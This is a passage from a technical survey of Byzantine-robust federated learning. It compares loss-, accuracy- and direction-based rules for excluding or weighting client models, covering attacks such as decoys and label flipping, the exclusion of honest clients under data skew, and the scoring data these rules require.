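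The mean can also be a strict threshold for BRCA's scores. The formula gives a loss $z$ standard deviations above the average a score of $e^{-2z}$, so the few best models raise the mean score sharply. If ten honest clients had normally distributed losses and only the loss score counted, eight would fail. If two of the ten were attackers with enormous losses, all eight honest clients would pass, because their losses would look almost equal by comparison. The second case is more likely in these experiments, where one fifth of the clients were malicious.

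On CIFAR-10, under the constant-value attack, BRCA reached 61.9% accuracy with two classes per client and 52.9% with one, while Krum reached 20.7% and 10%. But in BRCA the server also trains the averaged model on all the shared data, a step that Zhai and colleagues credit with 13.6 and 35.1 percentage points in the same two settings. Subtracting those gains leaves 48.3% and 17.8%, the same scores they report for Abnormal, an earlier detector that uses only parameters.

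The same match occurs in all twelve combinations of attack and data split. Either scoring clients on their own data made no measurable difference, or the gain from server training was calculated by comparing BRCA with Abnormal. Either way, the experiments do not show how much the loss check helps on its own.

### Exclusion over many rounds

Missing one round would do an honest client little harm if it were included in the next. If the scoring data were resampled each round, honest model 4, which barely misses the accuracy threshold, would pass in many rounds. Model 6, with an accuracy of 0.40, would pass only if the sample were extremely unrepresentative.

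Exclusion can also perpetuate itself. Suppose a server starts each round with a global model that cannot recognise 7s, and one client holds most of the 7s. That client has to make large changes to the model to fit its data, which may worsen the model's performance on other digits. The server then gives the client's model a poor score and excludes it. The next global model still cannot recognise 7s, so the client has to make large changes again and may be excluded again. If the server had included the client a few times, the global model would have started to recognise 7s, local training would have needed smaller changes, and the client's scores would probably have improved.

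In a network without a server, clients can exclude one another. Ten connected clients might start from the same parameters, five with data for the digits 0 to 4 and five with data for 5 to 9. After one training step, each model is slightly better on its owner's digits and slightly worse on the rest. When a client in the first group scores all ten models on its own data, its group's five models score slightly above the mean and the other five slightly below. Because the threshold is the mean, with no margin, the client drops the whole second group. Clients in the second group likewise drop the first. The gap between the groups then widens, and no client ever recognises more than five digits.

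Adding two clients that send Gaussian noise would reunite the groups under the loss rule, since the threshold would rise above every honest loss. The groups would stay separate under the accuracy rule. If models score 0.9 within a group, zero across groups and 0.1 for noise, the threshold is 0.39, which still excludes the other group. This extreme case would produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found under skew, where the loss rule did better than the accuracy rule, but it requires class sets that do not overlap. When they do overlap, knowledge can pass from one client to the next through shared classes, which may be how the accuracy rule in the LPE-TSR paper lost so little accuracy under skew.

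Distance-based rules can produce a model that recognizes only the most common classes. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained twenty honest clients on a version of MNIST in which each digit had a fraction as many examples as the one before. With non-IID clients, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. Karimireddy et al. explain that Krum and the median had learned only the two or three most common digits.

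Scores of 80% to 90% are possible with so few digits only if the test data had the same imbalance. Three digits would give at most 30% on a test set with equal numbers of each digit. But if each digit had 45% as many test examples as the one before, the first two would make up about 80% of the test set and the first three about 91%. Average accuracy can therefore be fairly high even when most of the classes are missing.

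Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a rule must pick honest clients and pick each of them about equally often. A mean threshold does not ensure this, and under strong skew it may make the selection less even.

UBAR, the defence that filters neighbours by distance and then by loss, also does badly on strongly skewed data. Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, tested it in a network of 30 clients, five of them malicious. They sorted MNIST by digit before dividing it, so most clients held only one or two digits. With logistic regression, UBAR stayed below 40% accuracy under all three attacks they tried, including ALIE. Clients may have learned little from neighbours with other digits, since a model that recognises only four digits cannot score above about 40% on the full test set. The paper does not report which neighbours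 UBAR accepted, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

The harm from excluding honest clients depends on what their data contains. Errami and Bergou's *Tolerating Outliers* gives the example of hospitals that train a diagnostic model together. A hospital with records of rare diseases or unusual responses to treatment may send an update that differs from all the others. A defence that treats every outlier as malicious would remove this information, and the model's recommendations could then be worse for the patients whose care most depends on it.

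### How often honest clients fail

Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of the final models but not how many honest models each rule excluded, so readers can't tell how closely the examples above resemble the paper's experiments.

*FUSE* (2026) reports exclusion rates for a method that screens updates largely by their direction. It ranks honest clients by their loss at the start of each round and counts how often the screen rejects them, pooling results from seven attacked conditions. On CIFAR-10, the screen rejected 3.15% of the clients in the half with the lowest losses and 1.44% of those in the next 30%. These two groups account for 74.5% of honest rejections. The fifth with the highest losses must therefore account for the other 25.5%, which implies a rejection rate of about 3.4%.

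The overall exclusion rate is about 2.7%, and clients with high losses were excluded only slightly more often than those with low losses. A screen can therefore keep most honest clients while defending against attacks. In the six-model example without attackers, a mean threshold excludes a third of the honest models when it uses loss and half when it uses accuracy. These fractions are not directly comparable with the 2.7% rate, because they come from a constructed example and the rate comes from experiments.

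The rate of exclusion also depends on the attack. In *FUSE*, Gaussian noise and attacks that enlarge an update never caused the screen to remove an honest client with a high loss. Removals were concentrated in attacks that place malicious updates close to honest ones, namely sign flipping on MNIST and ALIE on CIFAR-10 and AG News (a collection of news articles). Under these attacks, the screen removed the honest clients with the least typical mixtures of classes. The rates were lower early in training, while the honest losses were still close together. A mean threshold can exclude honest clients even then, because it compares scores only with their average, so a tiny difference can decide the outcome.

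### Local and global tests

Whether exclusion seems to help or hurt depends on the test data. The final model's test accuracy, like its score, is a sum of per-class accuracies weighted by each class's share of the data. If a client tests on data like its own, these weights equal those in the scoring data. Selecting models by score is then close to selecting them by test accuracy, and a neighbour's knowledge of other classes does not raise the result. On a test set with all ten digits, that knowledge may raise the accuracy of a client that holds four digits by up to 60 percentage points.

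DFedReweighting used local tests in its fairness experiments. Softmax weights at a temperature of 0.1 raised average accuracy on MNIST at Dirichlet 0.1 from 79.5% to 95.9%. On IID data, where local and global tests have the same mixture of classes, the gain was only 0.3 points, from 91.9% to 92.1% (both percentages are rounded).

A temperature of 0.01, at which many clients probably ignore their neighbours almost entirely, did just as well at Dirichlet 0.1, reaching 96.0%. Clients may therefore have gained mainly by ignoring their neighbours. Zhang and colleagues compare the method with plain averaging and a fairness method, but not with clients that train entirely alone. That baseline would show whether any of the gain came from choosing neighbours well.

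A client that trained alone on four of the ten digits might score 95% on a local test but could not exceed about 40% on the full test set. Which score matters depends on what the client will have to classify. A phone that only classifies its owner's photographs may need only the local classes. A hospital that may admit a patient with a disease missing from its own records needs the global model, and local tests would not show how much accuracy it lost by being excluded.

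### Fairness methods give high losses more weight

Some methods respond to a high loss in the opposite way. Agnostic federated learning (2019) minimises the worst loss that any client suffers, so it concentrates on the clients for which the shared model performs worst. A gentler method, q-FFL, from *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019), minimises

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, F_k(w)^{q+1},$$

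where $F_k(w)$ is the loss of the shared model $w$ on client $k$'s data and $p_k$ is the client's ordinary weight. The gradient of this sum multiplies each client's own gradient by $p_k F_k(w)^q$. With $q = 0$, the clients count as usual. With $q = 1$, a client with a loss of 2.0 gets five times the influence of one with a loss of 0.4, and larger values of $q$ widen the difference.

Fairness methods test the shared model on a client's data to find out how well it serves that client, whereas a threshold rule tests the client's model on someone else's data to find out how far to trust it. A client with a rare class is likely to do badly on both tests. A fairness method would therefore increase the client's weight in the same round that a threshold rule would reduce it to zero.

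Equation 13 combines both responses by excluding models whose loss exceeds the threshold and weighting the rest in proportion to their loss, as q-FFL does with $q = 1$. In the example with six honest models and no attackers, model 4, with a loss of 0.9, gets the largest share of the weight (37.5%), while model 5, with a loss of 1.4, gets none. A model's influence grows as its loss approaches the threshold and drops to zero just above it, which we would not expect from a rule designed for either fairness or robustness.

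The usual reply is that fairness methods assume honest clients. Under q-FFL, each client computes its own loss, which the server cannot independently check. If an attacker joined six honest clients whose losses total 5.8 and reported a loss of 50, it would get 90% of the influence with $q = 1$ and equal ordinary weights. Agnostic federated learning is at least as vulnerable, because it is designed to favor the client with the highest loss. A threshold rule prevents this kind of takeover but also excludes some of the clients that fairness methods are meant to protect.

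The two aims can easily clash in Zhang and colleagues' own framework. For clients with several objectives, they propose scoring each model by half its accuracy plus half its loss, and giving more weight to higher scores. An honest model with an accuracy of 0.9 and a loss of 0.4 scores 0.65, while Gaussian noise with a loss of 430 scores about 215. They propose no threshold for this combined score, so the rule as printed would give most or all of the weight to the noise.

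Giving extra weight to clients with high losses also does not always even out performance. In their tests without attackers on MNIST with four classes per client, a decentralized version of q-FFL cut the variance of local accuracy from 107 to 14 with $q = 0.5$ but raised it to 221 with $q = 0.1$. The softmax weights described earlier made accuracy more even than either setting, but they solve an easier problem because each client gets a model suited to its own classes, while q-FFL was designed to find one model for all clients.

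### A limit for every rule

Better scoring cannot remove the conflict entirely. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that an update very different from the rest may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or may come from an honest client with valuable specialised data. The server cannot tell which from the updates alone. Attackers can also use a "mimic" attack, in which they all copy one honest client so that its data counts several times over. No filter can separate the copies from the original by their content. With five attackers among 25 clients, the attack lowered Krum's accuracy on non-IID MNIST to 37.3%, compared with 90.4% on IID data.

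Copies of a good model can also cause the swamping described earlier, because they can lower the mean loss enough that weaker honest models fail the threshold.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved how large the unavoidable error is. They consider $n$ clients, of which $f$ are Byzantine, with $0 < f < n/2$. The aim is to minimise $\mathcal L_H$, the average loss of the honest clients. They assume that $\mathcal L_H$ is smooth and $\mu$-strongly convex, and that the honest clients' gradients satisfy

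$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla \mathcal L_i(w) - \nabla \mathcal L_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \|\nabla \mathcal L_H(w)\|^2$$

for every model $w$. The left side measures how much the honest clients disagree. $G > 0$ allows for disagreement that remains even at the best common model, and $B$ allows for disagreement that grows as the model moves away from it.

Under these assumptions, an algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ only if

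$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f\,G^2}{n - (2+B^2) f} .$$

With two attackers among twelve clients, the first condition requires $B^2 < 4$. If $B^2$ is 1, the error that no algorithm can avoid is $G^2/(24\mu)$. This error is three times as large if $B^2$ is 3, and it grows without limit as $B^2$ approaches 4. Beyond that point, no algorithm can guarantee any bound on the error, even though five sixths of the clients are honest.

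The proof uses two situations that the server cannot tell apart. A small version, with numbers chosen here for illustration, has twelve clients and a single parameter $w$. Two clients have the loss $(w-3)^2/2$, which is lowest at $w=3$. Two others have the loss $w^2/2$, which is lowest at $w=0$. The remaining eight have the loss $w^2/16$, which is also lowest at $w=0$ but rises only one eighth as fast. The parameter might matter mainly for recognising 7s, which only the first two clients have in their data.

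In the first situation, the two clients that want 3 are honest, and the two that strongly want 0 are attackers imitating honest clients. The best value for the ten honest clients is then $w = 2$. In the second situation, the clients that want 3 are the attackers, and the best value is $w = 0$. Since all twelve clients behave in exactly the same way in both situations, any rule has to choose the same $w$ for both:

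| Choice of $w$ | Excess loss if the outliers are honest | Excess loss if the outliers are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exclude them) | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 (compromise) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 (include them) | 0 | 0.60 |

Every choice has an error of at least 0.15 in one of the two cases. Allouah and colleagues construct similar cases with the outliers as far away as the limits on disagreement allow. If the first condition fails, those limits no longer bound the outliers' distance, so the unavoidable error can be arbitrarily large.

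The limit is weaker for models that can fit every honest client's data at once, as large neural networks often can. Each honest client's gradient is then zero at the best common model, so the disagreement that $G$ measures disappears there. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training such models can reach an exact solution despite attackers, if the attackers are few enough and the remaining disagreement is small enough. Honest clients agree more as training proceeds, which makes attackers easier to spot. Softmax regression on MNIST can't fit all the data this way, since its accuracy is about 92% even when the data is IID.

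Trusted scoring data can also provide information that the theorem does not account for. If a server has reliable examples of 7s, it can tell the two situations apart by testing whether the two outliers' models recognise them. A client without any 7s cannot run this test on its own data, whether it measures loss or accuracy.

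## Other ways to set the threshold and the weights

The mean threshold has two faults. Attackers can raise it by sending models with very large losses, and it excludes some honest models even when nobody attacks. A different threshold can easily fix the first fault. The second is harder to fix, and most methods that address it change the weights or the score rather than the threshold.

### Replacing the mean

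The simplest replacement is the median of the scores. If attackers send fewer than half of the models, the median stays within the range of the honest scores, however large the attackers' losses are. However, a median cut-off excludes about half of the models in every round.

A less strict cut-off adds a margin to the median. The client measures how far each loss lies from the median, takes the median of those distances, and multiplies it by 1.483, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data is normally distributed. A common choice is to exclude values that lie more than 2.5 times this result from the median. In the decoy example, with honest losses between 0.4 and 2.0 and attackers' losses of 5 and 400, the median is 1.15 and the median distance is 0.70. The cut-off is therefore about 3.7, which keeps all six honest models and excludes both attackers.

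The table applies several loss thresholds to the six honest models and the attacks from that example. Each cell gives the number of honest models kept, then the attackers' share of the total weight if all kept models have equal weight.

| Threshold | No attack | Crude | Subtle | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 6, 0% | 4, 33% | 6, 14% |
| Median | 3 | 4, 0% | 3, 40% | 4, 0% |
| Median plus margin | 5 | 6, 0% | 5, 29% | 6, 0% |
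| Two clusters | 4 | 6, 0% | 4, 33% | 6, 14% |
| Client's own loss (0.4) | 1 | 1, 0% | 1, 0% | 1, 0% |

The median with a margin is the best threshold here, although only the client's own loss stops the subtle attack. An attacker can still pass with a loss of up to about 3.7, but a decoy cannot move that limit. The margin does not solve the problem of skew. If most neighbours hold similar data, the median distance is small, and the one neighbour with unusual data far exceeds the threshold.

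Using the median as the threshold also makes the loss and accuracy rules more alike. Under the crude and decoy attacks, the median accuracy is 0.625, so the accuracy rule keeps the same four honest models as the loss rule. Extreme values no longer affect one threshold much more than the other, although the two scores can still rank models differently.

After its distance filter, UBAR uses the client's own loss as the threshold. Attackers cannot influence this threshold, but the client's own model usually has the lowest loss, and no neighbour in the table passes. This fits the high error rates that Fang and colleagues and Yang and Ghaderi measured for UBAR on skewed data. Accepting neighbours whose loss is up to three times the client's own would admit three of the five in this example, but the right multiple would change as the client's loss falls during training. BALANCE, which Fang and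 colleagues proposed later, has no loss test.

A fixed limit also resists decoys. In *FedIDM* (2026), the server applies a fixed limit, and also discards updates that point away from its own reference update and removes a set number of updates with the highest losses. But someone has to choose the limit in advance. A loss of 2.0 is reasonable in the first round on ten classes but poor in the last, so a fixed limit is either too strict early on or too lenient later.

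### Clustering the losses

A server can also look for a gap in the scores, as Kritharakis and colleagues do with two-means clustering. The server starts with the lowest and highest losses as centres, assigns each loss to the nearer centre, and moves each centre to the average of its group. It can repeat the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The server then uses only the updates from the low-loss group. This method doesn't require an estimate of the number of attackers.

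They tested this on IID data with ten clients, five of them malicious from round 15 of 50. Under label flipping, sign flipping and Gaussian noise, the low-loss group reached at least 98.3% accuracy on MNIST and 88.6% on Fashion-MNIST, both within half a percentage point of its accuracy without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacks lowered its accuracy by about two points.

Multi-Krum did as well as the performance-based method against sign flipping and noise, but under label flipping its accuracy fell to 49.8% on MNIST and 43.1% on Fashion-MNIST. All five attackers flipped labels in the same way, so their updates were at least as similar to one another as the honest ones were. The performance score still identified the attackers by their losses on correctly labelled images.

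Clustering always produces a high-loss group unless all the losses are equal, so it discards honest models even when nobody attacks. On IID data this made little difference to accuracy, which was 67.0% on CIFAR-10 compared with 67.3% for plain averaging. The experiments did not include skewed data, and the argument for the method assumes that honest clients have similar data.

Two-means clustering is also easier than the mean threshold to mislead with a decoy. In the example, the attacker with a loss of 5 passes the mean threshold only if the decoy's loss is at least 29.2. Under clustering, a decoy with a loss of 10 is enough, because the boundary starts halfway between the lowest and highest losses, at 5.2, and rises to 5.8 once the server recomputes the centres. Every attacker in a given run used the same attack, so the experiments could not reveal this weakness.

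### Adding models while the average improves

All the thresholds so far apply to each model separately. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) tests the average instead. The server sorts the clients' models by loss on its trusted data and starts with the best one. It then adds the others to the average one at a time, from best to worst, and stops when adding a model fails to reduce the loss of the average.

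An attacker gains nothing from a decoy here, because the decoy's high loss only puts it at the end of the queue. The server adds a moderately bad model only if it improves the average on the server's data. The final average has a loss no higher than that of the best single model, and therefore no higher than that of any honest client's model, even if only one client is honest. For ten clients, the procedure requires at most 19 loss measurements per round, compared with ten for a threshold.

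The method can stop too early because it adds models in order of their individual losses. Suppose a single parameter $w$ should be 0, the loss is $w^2$, and three honest clients send 1.0, 1.1 and −1.2. Averaging the first two gives 1.05, which is worse than 1.0, so the server stops and keeps 1.0, with a loss of 1. The average of all three is 0.3, with a loss of 0.09. Under label skew, the two best models may come from clients with the same classes, while the third comes from a client with the classes they lack. The paper describes its result as the best of all the running averages, but the printed algorithm stops at the first one that fails to improve. Checking every running average would avoid this error within the same limit of 19 measurements.

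The experiments ran for 50 rounds with ten clients, Dirichlet data splits, and three, five or eight attackers starting in round 10. The next table gives accuracy for FedGreed, then for multi-Krum, which was given the true number of attackers. Each figure is the average accuracy after the attack began, over three runs.

| Attack and attackers | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, α = 1 | Fashion-MNIST, α = 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, α = 1 | MNIST, α = 0.1 | MNIST, α = 1 |
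|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, 3 | 43.5 / 23.2 | 63.2 / 49.7 | 77.8 / 59.8 | 87.3 / 73.3 | 95.8 / 59.4 | 97.9 / 97.2 |
| Label flipping, 8 | 17.4 / 15.3 | 52.5 / 6.3 | 52.3 / 11.5 | 82.7 / 1.0 | 67.9 / 5.4 | 96.8 / 32.4 |
| Gaussian noise, 3 | 10.2 / 23.8 | 63.4 / 63.4 | 19.4 / 79.8 | 87.7 / 87.6 | 95.5 / 92.3 | 98.1 / 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise, 8 | 10.2 / 10.0 | 32.8 / 10.2 | 11.3 / 10.0 | 83.7 / 10.0 | 14.1 / 11.2 | 96.9 / 39.3 |

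With mild skew, FedGreed withstands eight attackers out of ten on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Multi-Krum scored 1.0% on Fashion-MNIST, far below random guessing, which means that the global model had learned the flipped labels almost perfectly. FedGreed also did no harm without attackers, a clear improvement on a rule that must always exclude at least one client. At α = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, it scored between 49.9% and 51.0% in three sets of runs, compared with 49.5% to 51.2% for plain averaging.

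Under strong skew, however, three clients sending mild Gaussian noise reduced FedGreed to random guessing on CIFAR-10 and close to it on Fashion-MNIST, where multi-Krum reached 79.8%. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that when each client has only a few classes, the best single honest model may make very little progress, so an attacker's loss can be just as low. The guarantee still holds, but it is weak if every honest model scores badly alone.

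The order of averaging could make this worse. An honest model trained on only a few of the ten classes can have a higher loss than a model that gives every class the same probability, so an attacker's model could come first in the queue. If adding one of these honest models does not improve it, the server stops and keeps the attacker's model alone, without computing the average of the honest clients' models, which might have been good.

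### Weights that fall as the loss rises

Weights proportional to $1/\text{loss}$ favour the best models, the reverse of equation 13, and can be used without a threshold. In the example with six honest models, the honest models' weights range from 29% (loss 0.4) to 6% (loss 2.0), so even the weakest honest client keeps some influence. The decoy and its accomplice together get 2.3%, compared with 46% under equation 13.

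Without a threshold, an attacker against softmax regression gains nothing by sending larger parameters to compensate for its small weight. Multiplying the parameters of an already confident and wrong model by ten multiplies its loss by about ten, so its weight falls by the same factor and its contribution to the average stays the same. Gaussian noise with a loss of 430 gets a weight of 0.03% and adds logits with a standard deviation of only about 0.08 to the averaged model.

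Inverse-loss weights do little against subtle attackers. Two attackers with losses of 0.8 would together get 23% of the weight, close to the 25% they would get in a plain average of eight models. The formula also doesn't cap the weight of a model with a very low loss. A client whose own model has a loss of 0.01 on its own training data would give that model almost all the weight, so clients in a network without a server could effectively end up training alone.

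Kundroo and colleagues use these weights in FedLBW, in a setting without attackers. The error bound in their theorem grows as the weights become more concentrated, so uneven weights are a concern here too. They suggest limiting the weights, adding a small constant, or smoothing the weights over several rounds.

A softmax of the negative loss has a similar effect, but its weights depend on the scale of the losses. If every loss halves during training, inverse-loss weights stay the same, while softmax weights at a fixed temperature become more equal. But softmax reduces the weight of models with large losses more sharply. At a temperature of 1, a model with a loss of 5 gets about 1% of the weight of one with a loss of 0.4, compared with 8% under inverse loss.

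Sageflow, a server-based defence from 2021, filters client models by entropy and gives less weight to models with higher loss. The entropy of a prediction, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. It is zero when the model is certain and highest when every class gets the same probability ($\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ for ten classes). The server discards models whose average entropy on public data is above a limit.

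Entropy and loss detect different attacks. An all-zero model has the highest possible entropy, although its loss can be lower than that of an honest client with only four digits. The honest model spreads most of its probability over those four digits, so its entropy is around 1.4 or less and it passes the entropy test. A label-flipping model can also pass if its predictions are confident, but its loss is high. An attacker can reduce the all-zero model's entropy by making it favour one digit, but on a balanced scoring set this raises its loss above 2.30. Sageflow is therefore a plausible defence against the attack that DFedReweighting left out, but it requires public data and adds another threshold to choose.

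### Penalties and learned weights

Errami and Bergou proposed linear scalarization in 2024 to avoid excluding honest outliers. An existing defence can divide the clients into trusted clients and suspects. The server then adds the two groups' objectives, with a smaller coefficient for the suspects. This reduces the suspects' influence but still lets the model learn something from their data.

The earlier example with twelve clients shows the benefit of this. Two outliers pulled a parameter towards 3, and the best value was 2 if they were honest and 0 if they were attackers. The server cannot tell which is true, so it has to count all twelve clients, including the two that pull strongly towards 0. If it multiplies the outliers' losses by a coefficient $c$, the total loss is lowest at $w = 6c/(2c+3)$. Equal weights ($c = 1$) give 1.2, and a coefficient of three quarters gives 1, which minimizes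 the worst-case error. In practice the server does not know the losses well enough to calculate this coefficient. A non-zero weight also lets arbitrarily large updates distort the average, so the server still has to limit their size.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) presents FedLAW, which learns the weights during training. (Kundroo and colleagues compare FedLBW with an older method that is also called FedLAW.) The server looks for weights that lead to a low weighted loss after the next step. The weights must add up to one, none may exceed a cap, and at most $s$ clients may have a non-zero weight.

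Each update takes two exchanges with the clients. The clients first send gradients, and the server takes a trial step using the current weights. The clients then measure their loss and gradient at the trial model and return both. For each client $i$, the server computes

$$h_i = w_i + \alpha\beta\,\langle g_i, \tilde g\rangle - \beta f_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the current weight, $g_i$ the client's original gradient, $\tilde g$ the weighted average gradient at the trial model, $f_i$ the reported loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. A client gains weight if its gradient agrees with the others' and loses weight if its loss is high. The server keeps the $s$ largest values, adjusts them to satisfy the limits, and uses the new weights for the real step.

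The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, split over 200 clients. At the higher skew setting, each example had a 90% chance of going to the group of clients assigned to its class. FedLAW's advantage was largest when 40% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10 under label flipping with lower skew, it reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the best rival. Under reversed gradients with higher skew, it reached 59.4%, compared with 56.2%. The weights usually settled within the first 20 rounds.

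The main difficulty is that the clients report their own losses. Suppose two honest clients have a gradient of 1 and an attacker has a gradient of −1, with equal weights, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$, and gradients that barely change at the trial model. The attacker's opposing gradient puts its $h_i$ only 0.03 below the honest clients', but reporting a loss of 0 when they report 1 adds 0.5 to its $h_i$. A false report can outweigh an opposing gradient because the small step size $\alpha$ multiplies the gradient term but not the loss.

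The cap on each weight limits what an attacker can gain this way. Parsa and colleagues also give a separate theorem for attackers who falsify both losses and gradients. The bound in their main theorem also contains the differences between honest clients' losses divided by $\alpha$, but they report that these differences were very small in their experiments, even with strong skew. The method needs a value for $s$, which requires some idea of how many clients are malicious. Each model update also needs twice the usual number of exchanges, though they argue that faster learning makes up for most of the increase.

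### Accuracy over many rounds

A threshold rule uses each score for only one round. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a record of scores across rounds, and it tests the global model instead of the clients' updates. Each client measures the global model's accuracy on its own labelled data and reports the result. A client with flipped labels should report a low accuracy, because a global model built mostly from honest clients' updates makes predictions that conflict with those labels.

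With $N$ clients, each starts with trust $1/N$. In every round the server computes the average reported accuracy $\bar a$ and changes client $j$'s trust by

$$\pm\, 0.1\,(a_j - \bar a)^2 ,$$

with a minus sign if the client's accuracy $a_j$ is below average. It then rescales the trust values to add up to one and uses them as weights. From the third round, the server counts how often each client's trust falls below 0.0005. At the sixth violation it excludes the client permanently.

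Squaring the difference removes one defect of the mean threshold, under which a client can lose all its weight for a tiny shortfall. With 100 clients and a starting trust of 0.01, an accuracy two percentage points below average lowers a client's trust by 0.00004 per round, so if we ignore the rescaling, the client could continue for more than 200 rounds before its trust fell to the limit. An accuracy ten points below average lowers trust by 0.001 per round and leads to exclusion after about fifteen rounds. An honest client whose classes the global model recognises poorly would therefore still be excluded, later than under the mean threshold but permanently.

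In the tests, 40% of clients swapped their labels in pairs, 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on. The server identified every attacker within 11 rounds on MNIST and 18 on CIFAR-10, and it excluded no honest client. On CIFAR-10 with Dirichlet 1.0, AntiFLipper's average accuracy was 68.2%, against 64.6% for the best of eight other methods. On MNIST with the same skew, its accuracy was 96.8%, against a best result of 97.0%. Rahman and colleagues ran no tests with stronger skew and acknowledge that persistent skew could make an honest client indistinguishable from an attacker.

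AntiFLipper also assumes that attackers can falsify only their labels. A client that could alter its report would claim average accuracy and keep its trust. Preventing this would require protected software or hardware on the client, so AntiFLipper does not defend against fully Byzantine clients. However, the server needs no scoring data. Clients do about 11% more computation than training alone requires. Testing on only a tenth of their data reduces this to about 1% and hardly changed the results on MNIST or on non-IID CIFAR-10.

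Keeping a record could help with other scores too. For example, a server could average each client's loss over ten rounds before applying a threshold. This would reduce the noise from small samples if the server drew fresh examples each round, but it would not reduce the effect of skew, which is the same in every round.

### Loss compared with direction

A server with trusted data can check the direction of an update instead of its effect on the loss. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, compared the two. Their angle filter keeps an update $\Delta$ if it makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with $-\nabla f_0$, the direction in which the server's own loss $f_0$ falls fastest. Their loss filter scores each update by

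$$-\langle \Delta, \nabla f_0\rangle - 0.1\,\|\Delta\|^2 ,$$

and removes the half with the lowest scores. The formula approximates how much the update would lower the server's loss. It needs one gradient per round, where an exact measurement would test every client's model.

The two filters differ because of the second term. Suppose the gradient has length 1, and two updates, of lengths 1 and 10, both make an angle of 60 degrees with the desired direction. The angle filter keeps both. The loss filter scores them 0.4 and −5, so the long update is far more likely to fail. In the experiment, half of the attackers reversed their updates and multiplied them by up to ten, and the other half trained on shifted labels.

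The server sampled 20 clients per round and combined the surviving updates with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It then limited the size of the result. In some runs the server also trained the model briefly on its own 900 images, giving the loss on them a small weight. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Dirichlet 0.1, first without server training and then with a weight of 0.05.

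| Malicious clients | No filter | Angle filter | Loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 / 71.6 | 61.9 / 69.3 | 67.4 / 68.4 |
| 30% | 61.4 / 62.1 | 43.6 / 62.4 | 52.0 / 65.7 |
| 60% | 11.8 / 12.0 | 11.1 / 12.2 | 11.8 / 36.0 |

Without server training, both filters made the results worse when 30% of clients were malicious. The geometric median already tolerates a minority of attackers, and the filters probably removed honest updates that it could have used. With server training, the loss filter was best in both settings with attackers. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, with 60% malicious clients and a server weight of 0.1, accuracy was 77.3% with the loss filter, 37.7% with the angle filter and 7.8% without a filter.

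Removing half of the updates can help even when attackers are in the majority. With 60% malicious clients, a typical round has 12 attackers and 8 honest clients. If the filter ranks them perfectly and removes the 10 worst, only 2 of the remaining 10 are attackers, few enough for the geometric median to handle. The same filter lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points when there were no attackers.

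A fixed fraction has another advantage over a fixed angle, which can reject every update. In some EMNIST runs with 30% malicious clients, accuracy fell to 35% with the angle filter but reached 84% with the loss filter. Mai and colleagues found that server training had taken the model to a point where every sampled client's update failed the angle test, so learning stopped. The loss filter always accepts about half of the updates, whatever their scores. Like the median, it excludes some honest updates but always leaves the server with some to use.

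The comparison favours loss, but partly for reasons unrelated to the metric. The loss filter accounts for the size of an update and removes a fixed share of updates, while the angle filter does neither. A fairer test of direction would limit every update to the same length before measuring its angle, and then remove the worst half.

### What the scoring data must contain

Most of these methods depend on trusted examples with correct labels. The examples have to cover the classes that the final model should recognise, and there must be enough of them to separate good models from bad ones. Attackers should not know which examples are used, or they could train a model to do well on exactly those.

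FedGreed gave the server half of the standard test set for scoring updates. This was 5,000 images, as many as an average client held for CIFAR-10. The images came from the same source as the training data and included every class. Mai and colleagues used much poorer data. For CIFAR-10 they used 900 images from another collection, which had no frogs, and for EMNIST they used 900 characters from a cursive computer font. Training on this data alone gave at most about 22% accuracy, but the data was still good enough to rank updates. Mai and colleagues did not report accuracy on frogs separately, so it is unclear whether the filter excluded clients with many frogs.

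Kundroo and colleagues repeated the training with six different scoring sets on the server, keeping 100 clients with CIFAR-10 data at Dirichlet 0.3. For each set, they also measured the rank correlation between its ordering of the clients and the balanced set's ordering, which is 1 if the orders are the same and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Scoring data | Rank correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
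| Balanced CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 1.0 | 0.97 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.6 | 0.98 | 71.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.1 | 0.98 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness changed | 0.81 | 71.6 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.42 | 70.0 |

About half of the method's gain over federated averaging may come simply from ignoring dataset size. In the last row, the scoring data were house numbers, whose labels have no meaningful connection to aeroplanes or cats, so the loss on them is almost useless for judging how well a model recognises CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was still 2.4 points above the 67.6% that federated averaging reached with the same clients, compared with a gain of 4.6 points with proper scoring data. The estimate of half is rough because the runs varied by one to three points. Kundroo and colleagues instead conclude that the method is robust to unsuitable scoring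 data.

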